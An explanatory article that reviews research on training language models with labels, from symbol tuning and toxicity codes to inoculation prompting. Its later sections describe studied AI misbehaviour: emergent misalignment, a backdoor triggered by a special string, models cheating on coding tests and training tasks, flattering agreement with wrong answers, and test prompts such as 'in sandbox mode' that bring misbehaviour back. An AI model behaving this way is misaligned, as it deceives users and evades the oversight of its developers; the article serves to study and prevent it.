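Arbitrary labels seem much harder to learn on RTE than in the film-review experiment, where 32 examples gave 91.5% accuracy with "cat" and "dog". With many arbitrary pairs, models struggled to reach 60% on RTE even with 64 examples. One likely reason is that, before fine-tuning, RoBERTa could already tell good reviews from bad ones but scored only 51.3% on RTE, so for RTE it had to learn the distinction as well as the labels for it.

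### Training a model to learn new labels

In the experiments so far, a model learns one pairing of classes and labels. Symbol tuning instead trains a model to learn new pairings from its prompts. Jerry Wei and colleagues describe the method in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*.

Each training prompt contained two to ten examples per class from one of 22 classification datasets, followed by a new item for the model to label. The experimenters removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letter combinations or unrelated words, drawn from about 30,000 symbols. Because the symbols changed from prompt to prompt, the model could not rely on remembering that "foo" once meant "positive" and had to work out each symbol's meaning from the examples. This training therefore rewarded the model for satisfying the renaming formula.

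They tuned the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models with 32 sequences per step, training the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models for 4,000 steps and the 540-billion-parameter model for 1,000. They then tested the models on eleven new datasets, using four examples per class and symbols not used in training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after tuning. Guessing would give 42.4%.

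| Model | Natural labels, instructions | Natural labels, no instructions | Arbitrary labels, instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62 billion, longer pre-training | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

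Tuning improved every model's performance with arbitrary labels. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with them than the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. The larger models also improved a little with natural labels, but the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points.

Symbol tuning also helped with flipped labels, although the training data contained none. On six two-class datasets, accuracy measured against the flipped labels rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 for the largest. The instruction-tuned models started so far below chance that their average accuracy after symbol tuning was still only about 50%. On a few datasets, including one for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the symbol-tuned models did much better than chance.

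Symbol tuning trains a model to rely less on what labels mean, at least relative to the examples. The smallest model probably came to use label meanings less, since it got worse where they would have helped. The larger models kept their accuracy with natural labels, so they may have gained mostly by learning more from the examples. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish using label meanings less from learning more from the examples, but the margins with natural and flipped labels could.

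Models gained most of symbol tuning's benefit with arbitrary labels when only 16% of the training data came from symbol tuning and the rest came from instruction tuning. They kept getting better at following flipped labels as the symbol-tuning share rose. Tuning on only one or two datasets helped with arbitrary labels but reduced accuracy with natural ones.

Later work reached similar results with other methods. In *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024) left the answers unchanged and chose the examples more carefully. Each prompt contained two to eight examples that needed the same kind of reasoning as the question. From the suitable examples, the method picked those that made the current model least likely to answer correctly, so that the model couldn't simply copy from a near-identical example.

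They trained models with one and three billion parameters on carefully selected examples from two question-answering datasets, one of them synthetic. With nonsense labels, these models lost less accuracy than models trained on dozens or thousands of tasks, which included many more ordinary labels. But training on randomly selected examples from the same two datasets also made models more robust, so the synthetic data explains part of the effect. With flipped labels, careful selection was no better than random selection for the smaller model. Careful selection had a clearer benefit on new tasks, where it beat random selection on 41 of 60 tasks with the smaller model and 45 with the larger one.

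*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (Agrawal and Ganapathy, 2025) adapted symbol tuning to a 13-billion-parameter model that takes speech and text. It also tested a harder version that kept the real class names but swapped their definitions with one another from one training batch to the next. "Neutral" might mean approval in one batch and criticism in the next, so the model had to use the definitions.

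After training on sentiment, the model classified bank conversations into 18 types with five examples in the prompt. Its F1 score was 19.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 22.6 after training with fixed symbols and 47.0 after training with changing definitions. On the sentiment task itself, where fixed meanings help, the order was reversed, with scores of 64.7, 63.2 and 54.3.

### When random text also helps

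Developers sometimes train a model to produce an explanation along with the label. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) replaced the explanations with random words to test whether any improvement in accuracy came from the reasons in the explanations.

Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations to rate how natural, comprehensive and relevant the responses were. Larger models had supplied the ratings and explanations used for training. Training with explanations gave a lower test loss on the ratings than training without them in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. For naturalness, a model trained on a mixture of six datasets had an average squared error across seven test sets of about 0.018 without explanations and 0.012 with them.

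They then tried three main kinds of random text on the naturalness ratings. Words drawn from all the explanations, regardless of the conversation or its rating, worked better than training with ratings alone. Words drawn only from explanations for the same rating worked even better, perhaps because words typical of low ratings still carried information about the score. Random dictionary words did not reliably help, and on some test sets they did slightly worse than no explanation.

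Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from memorizing the training ratings. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data. Another possibility is that practice with the vocabulary of reviews helps, which would explain why dictionary words did less well.

A gain from added text does not prove that the model understood it. The real explanations always beat the random words, so their content or structure probably helped too. The benefit of that content is the difference between real explanations and a good placebo, which is smaller than the difference between real explanations and none. A stricter placebo than random words would be a fluent explanation written for another conversation with the same rating.

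### What to vary in a fine-tuning test

Practitioners testing whether label meaning matters should use several amounts of training data. Meaningful words may have a large advantage with 16 examples per class that disappears with 256, though on a harder task it may take thousands of examples to disappear. A test with only one amount could miss the advantage if data is plentiful, or exaggerate its practical importance if data is scarce.

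An experiment should use more than one arbitrary pair of words and test each pair in both orders, because results differed between the two orders of "cat" and "dog". Several meaningful pairs are also useful, because "yes" and "agree" can give very different results. The prompt and the number of training steps should stay the same across pairs.

The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. In the film-review experiment, "dog" and "cat" beat the reversed pair by 3.0 points, but the standard deviations were 5.4 and 6.9. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference with five training sets would be

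√((5.4² + 6.9²) / 5) ≈ 3.9

so the difference could easily be chance. About 34 training sets per condition would bring the standard error down to 1.5 points, half the observed difference. Using the same training sets for both pairs may reduce that number, and repeating each set with several random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the training process itself.

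## Training with words or codes that describe the data

A developer can fine-tune a model on both good and bad responses, instead of discarding the bad ones, and put a condition label before each response to record its quality or source. At deployment, the developer supplies the desired label.

As before, q is the request, c the condition label, r the response and D the training set. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

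average over D of log P_θ(r | c, q)

This is ordinary language-model training with the label added to the prompt. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derive the best possible solution:

P(r | c, q) = P(r | q) × P(c | r, q) / P(c | q)

P(r | q) is how often response r follows request q in the training data, P(c | r, q) is how often that response to q gets label c, and P(c | q) is how often any response to q gets label c.

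Suppose 60% of the replies to a complaint are polite and 40% are rude. A classifier puts label A on 90% of the polite replies and 20% of the rude ones, and label B on the rest. Label A covers 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 of the replies, so a fully trained model given A writes a polite reply with probability 0.54/0.62, or 87%. Given B, it writes a polite reply with probability 0.06/0.38, or 16%. If the developer shuffled the labels, both figures would be 60%.

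These numbers would be the same if A were the word "polite", the word "rude" or a random string. Wording can still affect how quickly the model approaches the solution and what it does with a label that never occurs in the data, where the formula is undefined because P(c | q) is zero.

### Labels that are openly codes

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used codes to make GPT2-large less toxic. The model continued 85,000 prompts, and an automatic service scored each continuation for toxicity. The researchers sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups and gave each group its own token. They trained the model on all five groups, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. They then had the model write new continuations given the token for the least toxic group, added these to the pool, and repeated the cycle.

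When 25 continuations were sampled per prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for the model trained with Quark. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains directly on the score, reduced this to 4.4% but produced less fluent text than Quark. Throughout training, the Quark model's text was least toxic when it was given the best code and more toxic with each worse code, so the model distinguished all five.

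The codes contributed to the result. On validation prompts, a version trained without codes on only the best group produced toxic continuations for 14.6% of prompts, compared with 3.5% for the full method. A version trained with the code on only the best group did so for 1.4%, but its text was much less fluent and varied. Text from the other groups therefore seems to have helped the model stay fluent.

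Because the experimenters sorted the pool again in every round, the "best group" label came to mark text that was less and less toxic. An opaque code can therefore lead a model to produce better text than was common in the original data, as long as the model sometimes produces such text and the scorer rates it higher.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pre-training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence or line of code according to an automatic score. Text generated after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pre-training. They also tested the method on avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide. They compared five ways to use the scores, including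 discarding low-scoring documents, and only labelling gave one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks.

The tokens have meaningful names, but each is represented as a single new token rather than as English words. A model trained from scratch has no earlier associations with them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that in the fine-tuning experiments, both tokens started with the average of the other tokens' values plus a little random noise. In either case, nothing in the model indicated before training which token stood for good text.

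The timing of the labels also mattered. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 when labels were used throughout pre-training and 0.0018 when they were used only in the second half. The "good" token was not a reliable safeguard in either case. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that brought out bad behaviour, the models with labels resisted much better than the ordinary one, but the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

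### Replacing the codes with words

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept Quark's procedure but described the five groups in words. The labels ranged from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" for toxicity, and from "Horrible" to "Excellent" for summaries of online posts.

| Measure | Codes (Quark) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | 0.148 | 0.082 |
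| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Summaries: average score from a reward model | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| Summaries: share preferred to PPO's by GPT-4 | 36% | 50% |

The toxicity comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters did not retrain Quark but scored the released model's text with a newer version of the toxicity service. That update alone lowered Quark's average score by 0.048, from 0.196 to 0.148, while the gap between codes and words is 0.066. Quark had also learned from the older version's scores, whereas the model with word labels learned from the newer version's.

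The summary comparison is better controlled. The experimenters trained both versions themselves, from the same six-billion-parameter model and with the same reward model. Both sets of labels marked five levels of the same score, so the words added no information about any particular summary. The version with words learned faster and did better against PPO. With 1,000 test posts, the choice of posts is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, but variation between training runs could. The gap in the reward model's score was much smaller, and the version with codes stayed closer to the starting model's fluency.

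Even this result does not show that the meaning of "Excellent" helped. Familiar words may be easier to learn from than new tokens, and the word labels also came with a different prompt format. The comparison did not test familiarity by using five unrelated words in the same format, or test meaning by swapping "Excellent" with "Horrible".

The experimenters also compared words with numbers in a dialogue task. GPT-3.5 sorted responses into four categories, and each category was labeled with either a phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful" or a matching string such as "harmful:0, helpful:2". After training with phrases, responses in the best category became 49% more common and harmful ones 50% less common. After training with strings, the model became less harmful mainly by being less helpful. Both sets of labels grouped the responses identically, so extra information cannot explain the difference.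 But the strings are not opaque codes, because they contain the words "harmful" and "helpful", and they differ from one another by only a digit or two. The model trained on strings also drifted much further from ordinary text, which suggests its training was less stable.

More detailed wording did not help. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short comment on each summary instead of choosing from five labels, the average reward was 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote contradictory comments about the same summary, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency explains the result.

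### Whole comments as labels

Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form comments. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and collected one correct and one incorrect answer to each maths problem. GPT-5-nano commented on every answer, and they trained the model to produce the answer given the problem and the comment. In a second stage, the model answered new problems when prompted with favourable comments, GPT-5-nano commented on the new answers, and they continued training on these answers and comments.

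Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano prompt. On one of the tests, the model trained on comments was 68.5% accurate when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% accurate when it contained a fully negative one. An instruction-tuned Qwen model without this training stayed between 76% and 78% whatever the comment.

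The near-tie with GRPO is poor evidence about wording, because the methods differ in their training procedure as well as in what the model sees. Comments also carry information that a score leaves out, such as whether an answer is too long. When Luo and colleagues replaced reviewers' comments with more casual ones, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, with other conditions equal. But the reviewers' comments were also more precise, so the comparison changed both style and information.

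Replacing each comment with its own code would not settle the question either, because if nearly every comment is different, thousands of codes would occur only once and the model could learn nothing general from them. The large gap between positive and negative comments shows that the model used something the comments had in common. That could be their meaning or a few recurring words, such as "correct" and "incoherent", that worked as codes. Testing the model on new comments that avoid all the common words from training would help to separate these explanations. A fairer coded control would reduce each comment to a few ratings, then write the same ratings once in words and once in codes.

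Training on comments also has side effects. When the favourable comments included praise for concision, the answers became shorter, attracted more such praise and became shorter still, which made training unstable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques.

### Web addresses and the hashed-address test

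In pre-training, a label can record where a document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, and left it out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without labels. The models learned to predict the document but not the address. The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and measured their average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no address in the prompts.

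| Text before each training document | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website address | 56.7 |
| Full page address | 56.8 |
| Only the address's ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A topic phrase, such as "technology leader biography" | 56.6 |

A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Hashing the addresses into random strings reduced it by the same amount. The hashes still showed which documents came from the same website, but they contained nothing readable, and related addresses no longer resembled each other. Gao and colleagues conclude that grouping documents is enough to make pre-training more efficient.

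The experimenters trained each model only once, so meaning could still have a small effect despite the equal scores. With roughly 10,000 test questions, each average score has a sampling error of about half a point, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answered the same questions. The test prompts contained no addresses, so the test shows only how labels affect training, not whether a user could steer the model as well with hashed addresses as with readable ones.

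Gao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which a model was trained on a mixture of artificial biographies and unrelated text. The model memorised more of the biographies when a single special token preceded each one. The token only had to distinguish the biographies from the other text.

Models can come to depend on such labels. Without the final unlabelled stage, the model trained on addresses scored 50.3 when tested without them, well below the standard model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related problem in models trained on artificial languages, where those trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they matched the models trained without labels at this and did better on the tasks that followed.

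### Topic words

The topic phrases and hashed addresses scored almost the same, but they also group documents differently, one by topic and the other by website. A matched test would replace each topic phrase with its own code and leave the groups unchanged. Two later studies give only indirect evidence, because they compare kinds of label with one another.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Each topic label combined one of 24 subjects, such as "Health", with one of 24 formats, such as "Knowledge Article". Average accuracy on nine tests was 46.7% both with and without these labels, and 47.8% with full page addresses. They could not reproduce the gain from the two-stage method of Gao and colleagues, possibly because the data, models and tests differed.

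*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up with finer labels. Accuracy rose to 47.3% when a language model described each document's topic and format in its own words. Two-digit quality scores also gave 47.3%, while scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 gave 46.6%. Numbers that divided the documents finely enough therefore helped as much as topic words.

They also tried adding the same five new tokens before every document. These gave 47.1%, although they had no meaning and did not distinguish one document from another. The model had learned to attend to them differently depending on a document's quality, so it may have used them to store information it had inferred. The start of a web address, which is also nearly the same for every document, gave no improvement. A gain of a few tenths of a point from topic words is therefore weak evidence that the model used their meaning.

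Topic words were more useful for steering. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes a way to amplify a label's effect at deployment:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The score is the number the model assigns to each possible next token, before conversion to a probability. With γ = 1 the label has its normal effect, and larger values exaggerate that effect. With γ = 4 and a label for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". With γ = 1.5 and a health label, the topic-trained model's continuations of health prompts were rated 9.07 out of 10 by GPT-4o, compared with 8.01 without the label. The standard model's rating hardly changed.

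Fan and colleagues value labels such as "Health" because people can read them. A user can guess that "Health" will bring up medical text but would have to look up a code. That is a good reason to use words even if the model would respond equally well to codes.

### Choosing a known behaviour or describing a new one

Codes are enough when the desired behaviour is already in the training data and a classifier can identify it. A code also takes up one token and has no unwanted associations. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can erase the tokens for the most toxic groups before releasing a model. Words may make learning faster, as in the summary experiment, but a developer with plenty of data may not need the extra speed.

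A user can't use codes to request a quality that the labels never recorded. A model trained with five toxicity codes has no code for "blunt but fair", and it would need more training to learn what a new token meant. Separate codes for tone and accuracy might let a user combine the two in a new way, but they still wouldn't describe a third quality. To request one, the user needs words that the model already associates with the behaviour.

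Gao and colleagues made up a suitable website name for each test, such as one for a "fact quiz master", and placed it before the questions. This raised the average score of the model trained with web addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the standard model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Since the websites did not exist, any effect specific to a name had to come from its readable parts. However, part of the gain might come from having any address in the position where addresses appeared during training. Using an invented address with an irrelevant name would test this.

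Luo and colleagues hope comments will work in a similar way. They compare their method to image generators that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfing separately. A model trained on answers described as "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might likewise write one that is correct and fast. In their maths tests, however, the favourable comments came from a pool that GPT-5-nano had written about actual answers during training, so the gain to 38.7% did not require the model to understand a new kind of request.

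## Training prompts that name an unwanted behaviour

A developer can also label a behaviour to get rid of it. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for an unwanted behaviour that the training examples contain, and the developer drops the request at deployment. The developer hopes the model will associate the behaviour with the request and not show it otherwise. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

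Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then wrote capitalised Spanish on other subjects too. In two further runs, they kept the same answers but added a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) to every training example. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model was tested without it and answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

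The method also worked when the two behaviours never occurred in the same answer. After training on half Spanish and half French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish training answers came with the prompt about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

### What the prompt's meaning could contribute

In the second run, every training example had the same prompt, so the data don't show what the model should do without it. Always writing Spanish and writing it only on request would both fit the data perfectly.

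Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. As with label words, the push from training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct option. Suppose GPT-4.1 starts an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.95 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the prompt and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as large. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays near full strength. This explanation requires the prompt to make Spanish more likely before fine-tuning starts.

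But the prompt could also work as an arbitrary code. If every example starts with the same string, the model may learn to write capitalised Spanish whenever that string is present, whatever the string means. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. The first two rows of the table follow their comparison, and the last two give the results we would expect if only one of the two processes occurred.

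| | Inoculation | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour affected | Mainly the unwanted one | Everything the examples teach |
| Text needed | A prompt relevant to the unwanted behaviour | Any fixed pattern |
| Expected effect of a fixed, irrelevant prompt | None | Suppresses wanted and unwanted behaviour |
| Expected effect of using many rewordings | Unwanted behaviour stays suppressed | Both kinds of behaviour return |

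Conditionalization alone can't explain the Spanish experiment, because both prompts were fixed strings and each mainly removed the trait it named. Conditionalization may still have contributed, since the prompt about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well. Tan and colleagues did not see this in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

### Changing what the prompt describes

Models trained on insecure code often misbehave in other ways too, such as expressing anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent it with four training prompts, including the insecure-code prompt and the similarly worded placebo mentioned earlier.

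| Prompt | Content | Reduced the wider misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| General | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
| Specific | The assistant's code often contains a subtle error | Yes |
| Placebo | Users often ask the assistant for code | No |
| Trigger | A meaningless string | No |

All four prompts were fixed, so the model had the same opportunity to learn to make the behaviour conditional on each prompt, and the difference must come from what the prompts describe. Fairly small changes of wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, while those that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective.

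The general prompt also worked when the training answers expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers causes some emergent misalignment, although they contain nothing malicious. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still associates the answers with malice, and that the prompt accounts for this association in advance. If they are right, a prompt has to match what the model associates with the training data in order to work.

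In another experiment, the training data contained a backdoor, so that the code was insecure only when a special string appeared in the user's message. When the string was present, the trained model also misbehaved in ways other than writing insecure code. A training prompt that described an assistant as evil only in the presence of "an unusual token" greatly reduced this effect, even though the prompt didn't include the string itself. Prompts that mentioned evil or unusual behaviour, but no token, reduced it much less.

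Wichers and colleagues used restaurant reviews to make an even closer comparison. In their training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The model regained much of the lost accuracy when the training prompt stated that reviews about ambience have higher ratings. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse. The prompts differed mainly in the category they named, so their length and sentence structure can't explain the result.

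### Associations taught just before training

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's effect can depend on something the model has only recently learned. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice", in Spanish when it was "You are Bob", and in ordinary English when it was "You are a helpful assistant". Then they trained the model on capitalised Spanish answers, with either the Alice or the Bob prompt throughout. If the model uses what it has learned about the names, the Bob prompt should keep it from learning to answer in Spanish, and the Alice prompt should keep it from learning to answer in capitals.

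Both names had an effect in the expected direction. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct statement about speaking Spanish, while "You are Alice" was weaker than a direct statement about capitals. "You are Alice" made uncapitalised Spanish answers more likely under a neutral prompt, but their average log-probability levelled off at about −5, which corresponds to a probability below 1%.

The names did not work as inoculation prompts before the model had learned the associations. This is strong evidence against the idea that only the string matters, because "You are Bob" stayed the same and only the model's knowledge of Bob changed. Two names are too few to show why Alice's worked less well. The model may have learned her association less well, or capitals may be harder to suppress.

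### Whether a stronger request inoculates better

If a prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour likely before training, prompts that elicit more of the behaviour at that stage should suppress more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues measured both effects for a range of prompts and found correlations of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassment in replies to Reddit posts, and 0.57 both for agreeing with a user's wrong maths answer and for writing code that passes only the visible test.

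The squared correlations show that a straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation for the reviews, 48% for harassment and 32% for the other two behaviours. The comparison also included neutral and unrelated instructions, which mostly produce little of the behaviour and suppress little of it. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

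The exceptions are hard to explain only by how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour before training. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Three instructions made the model agree with users very often before training, yet did little as inoculation prompts. In the coding task, a worked example of cheating produced no cheating in Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model, but inoculated it well.

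The hardest result to explain comes from Qwen 2 base, which had not learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat on coding tasks before training, but they still reduced cheating after training. Four unrelated instructions were much less effective. The model may have started to connect the prompt with cheating during fine-tuning, and a relevant description could have made that connection easier to learn. Riché and Warncke similarly propose that the prompt's meaning helps the model quickly learn a condition that applies mainly to the unwanted behaviour. Meaning would then determine which behaviour the model connects with the prompt, even if the prompt has no visible effect before training.

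These experiments all used fixed training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that requests bad behaviour can also change the training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a large success in this setting by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025), who used inoculation prompts on a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, seem to have found the opposite, because their "please hack" prompt led to the highest average rate of misalignment. However, the rates were low on all but one of their tests and the error bars were fairly wide, so this is weak evidence against the Anthropic result.

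### Irrelevant and reworded prompts

The strongest evidence for conditionalization comes from Riché and Warncke, who repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers. They compared ordinary inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, which keep the fixed pattern without the meaning. They also compared them with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, which preserve the meaning but largely remove the pattern. The table gives their rating of the evidence for three effects.

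| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rewording brings back the wanted trait, and sometimes the unwanted one | A fixed inoculation prompt suppresses both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
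| Cheating on stated criteria | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate |

Conditionalization was clearest in the style pairs, where some irrelevant prompts suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted style. When the researchers tested the models with no prefix instead of a neutral one, every irrelevant prompt suppressed both styles completely.

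In the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts instead made both traits carry over better to new subjects. The ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed both traits, not just the one it named, so it was less selective than in the original experiment. On insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, but a general prompt about misalignment failed to. This conflicts with Tan and colleagues' finding that the general prompt works and a meaningless string doesn't. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and only one training run per data point, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

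Replacing one neutral system prompt with another between training and testing also reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Neither prompt described bad behaviour, so such a description cannot explain the reduction. Comparing an inoculated model with one trained and tested under the same prompt therefore overstates the effect of inoculation, because any change of prompt would cause some of the suppression.

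Rewording the prompt helped most with two of the style pairs. The wanted style almost disappeared with a single fixed prompt but came back with many rewordings, while the unwanted style stayed suppressed. In most other experiments, the unwanted behaviour came back as well. Rewording eliminated the whole reduction in emergent misalignment on insecure code and most of it on the data about cheating.

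These losses are hard to reconcile with a purely semantic explanation, since the rewordings asked for the same thing. But the losses don't measure conditionalization exactly because, as Riché and Warncke point out, varied wording may also slow how quickly the model learns to tie the unwanted behaviour to the request. They conclude that indiscriminate conditionalization explains part of the published effect, that the size of this part varies greatly between experiments, and that inoculation is mostly genuine where it works well.

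They also identify a confound that could make meaningful prompts seem more effective than they are. If a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, and the model already complies, it has almost nothing left to learn, so it picks up neither the unwanted behaviour nor anything useful from the data. Prompts that asked directly for harmful medical advice or insecure code may have worked partly for this reason. Tan and colleagues' general prompt largely avoids the problem, because their inoculated models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

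The balance may also depend on which text the model is trained to predict. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the model was trained to predict the prompt as well as the answer.

### A token that gets its meaning from documents

Researchers can use a new token to keep the training prompt the same and change only what the model has learned about it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a "quarantine token" to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had not yet been fine-tuned. They then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of artificial documents, mixed with an equal amount of its earlier training text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode, for safety research, and normally everywhere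 else.

After some ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous advice on finance, medicine and extreme sports. A token in the system prompt put each conversation in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without this token, on new questions about the same topics and on six broader tests of misalignment.

A control model that saw the same prompts but none of the documents gave misaligned answers 49% of the time on the trained topics, no better than with no intervention. With the documents, the rate was 21%, and on the wider tests it fell from 41% to 17%. The control isn't perfectly matched, because it read the token's name as several ordinary tokens instead of a single new one. Even so, as with Bob's name, a fixed and distinctive string didn't help until the model had learned what it stood for.

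The researchers also wrote documents in which the token stood for something harmless. In one set, the AI systems in quarantine mode related every question to baking. In another they related every question to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third they behaved exactly as usual. These documents also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9.3 percentage points on the trained topics and 13.3 on the wider tests. Documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by an average of 31.5 and 20.3 points. The harmless documents therefore had roughly 30% of the effect on the trained topics and about two thirds of the effect on the wider tests.

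We can't attribute that share to pattern alone, because two of the three harmless sets still taught the model that behaviour changes in quarantine mode. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents didn't prevent misalignment from spreading, while a mixture of documents on several kinds of unsafe behaviour prevented it in every run.

The results did not carry over reliably to other sizes of Nemotron. The method did not work consistently in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the wider tests but not noticeably on the trained topics, and documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The evidence that the taught content matters therefore comes mainly from the 120-billion-parameter model, for which the researchers had tuned their settings. Even in that model, more documents didn't always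 help. The rate on the trained topics was 38% after training on 1.8 billion tokens of documents, compared with 26% for a similar model trained on 300 million.

An ordinary inoculation prompt, written in 64 different wordings, did better than the token on the trained topics and about as well on the wider tests. Varying the wording did not prevent inoculation here, which qualifies the findings on rewording.

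### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If a model has tied bad behaviour to the meaning of a prompt, it should also behave badly when given another prompt with the same meaning, but not when given one with the opposite meaning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this first with words related to "quarantine". None of the prompts in the table contains the special token.

| System prompt at testing | Misaligned on trained topics (%) | Misaligned on wider tests (%) |
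|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21 | 17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
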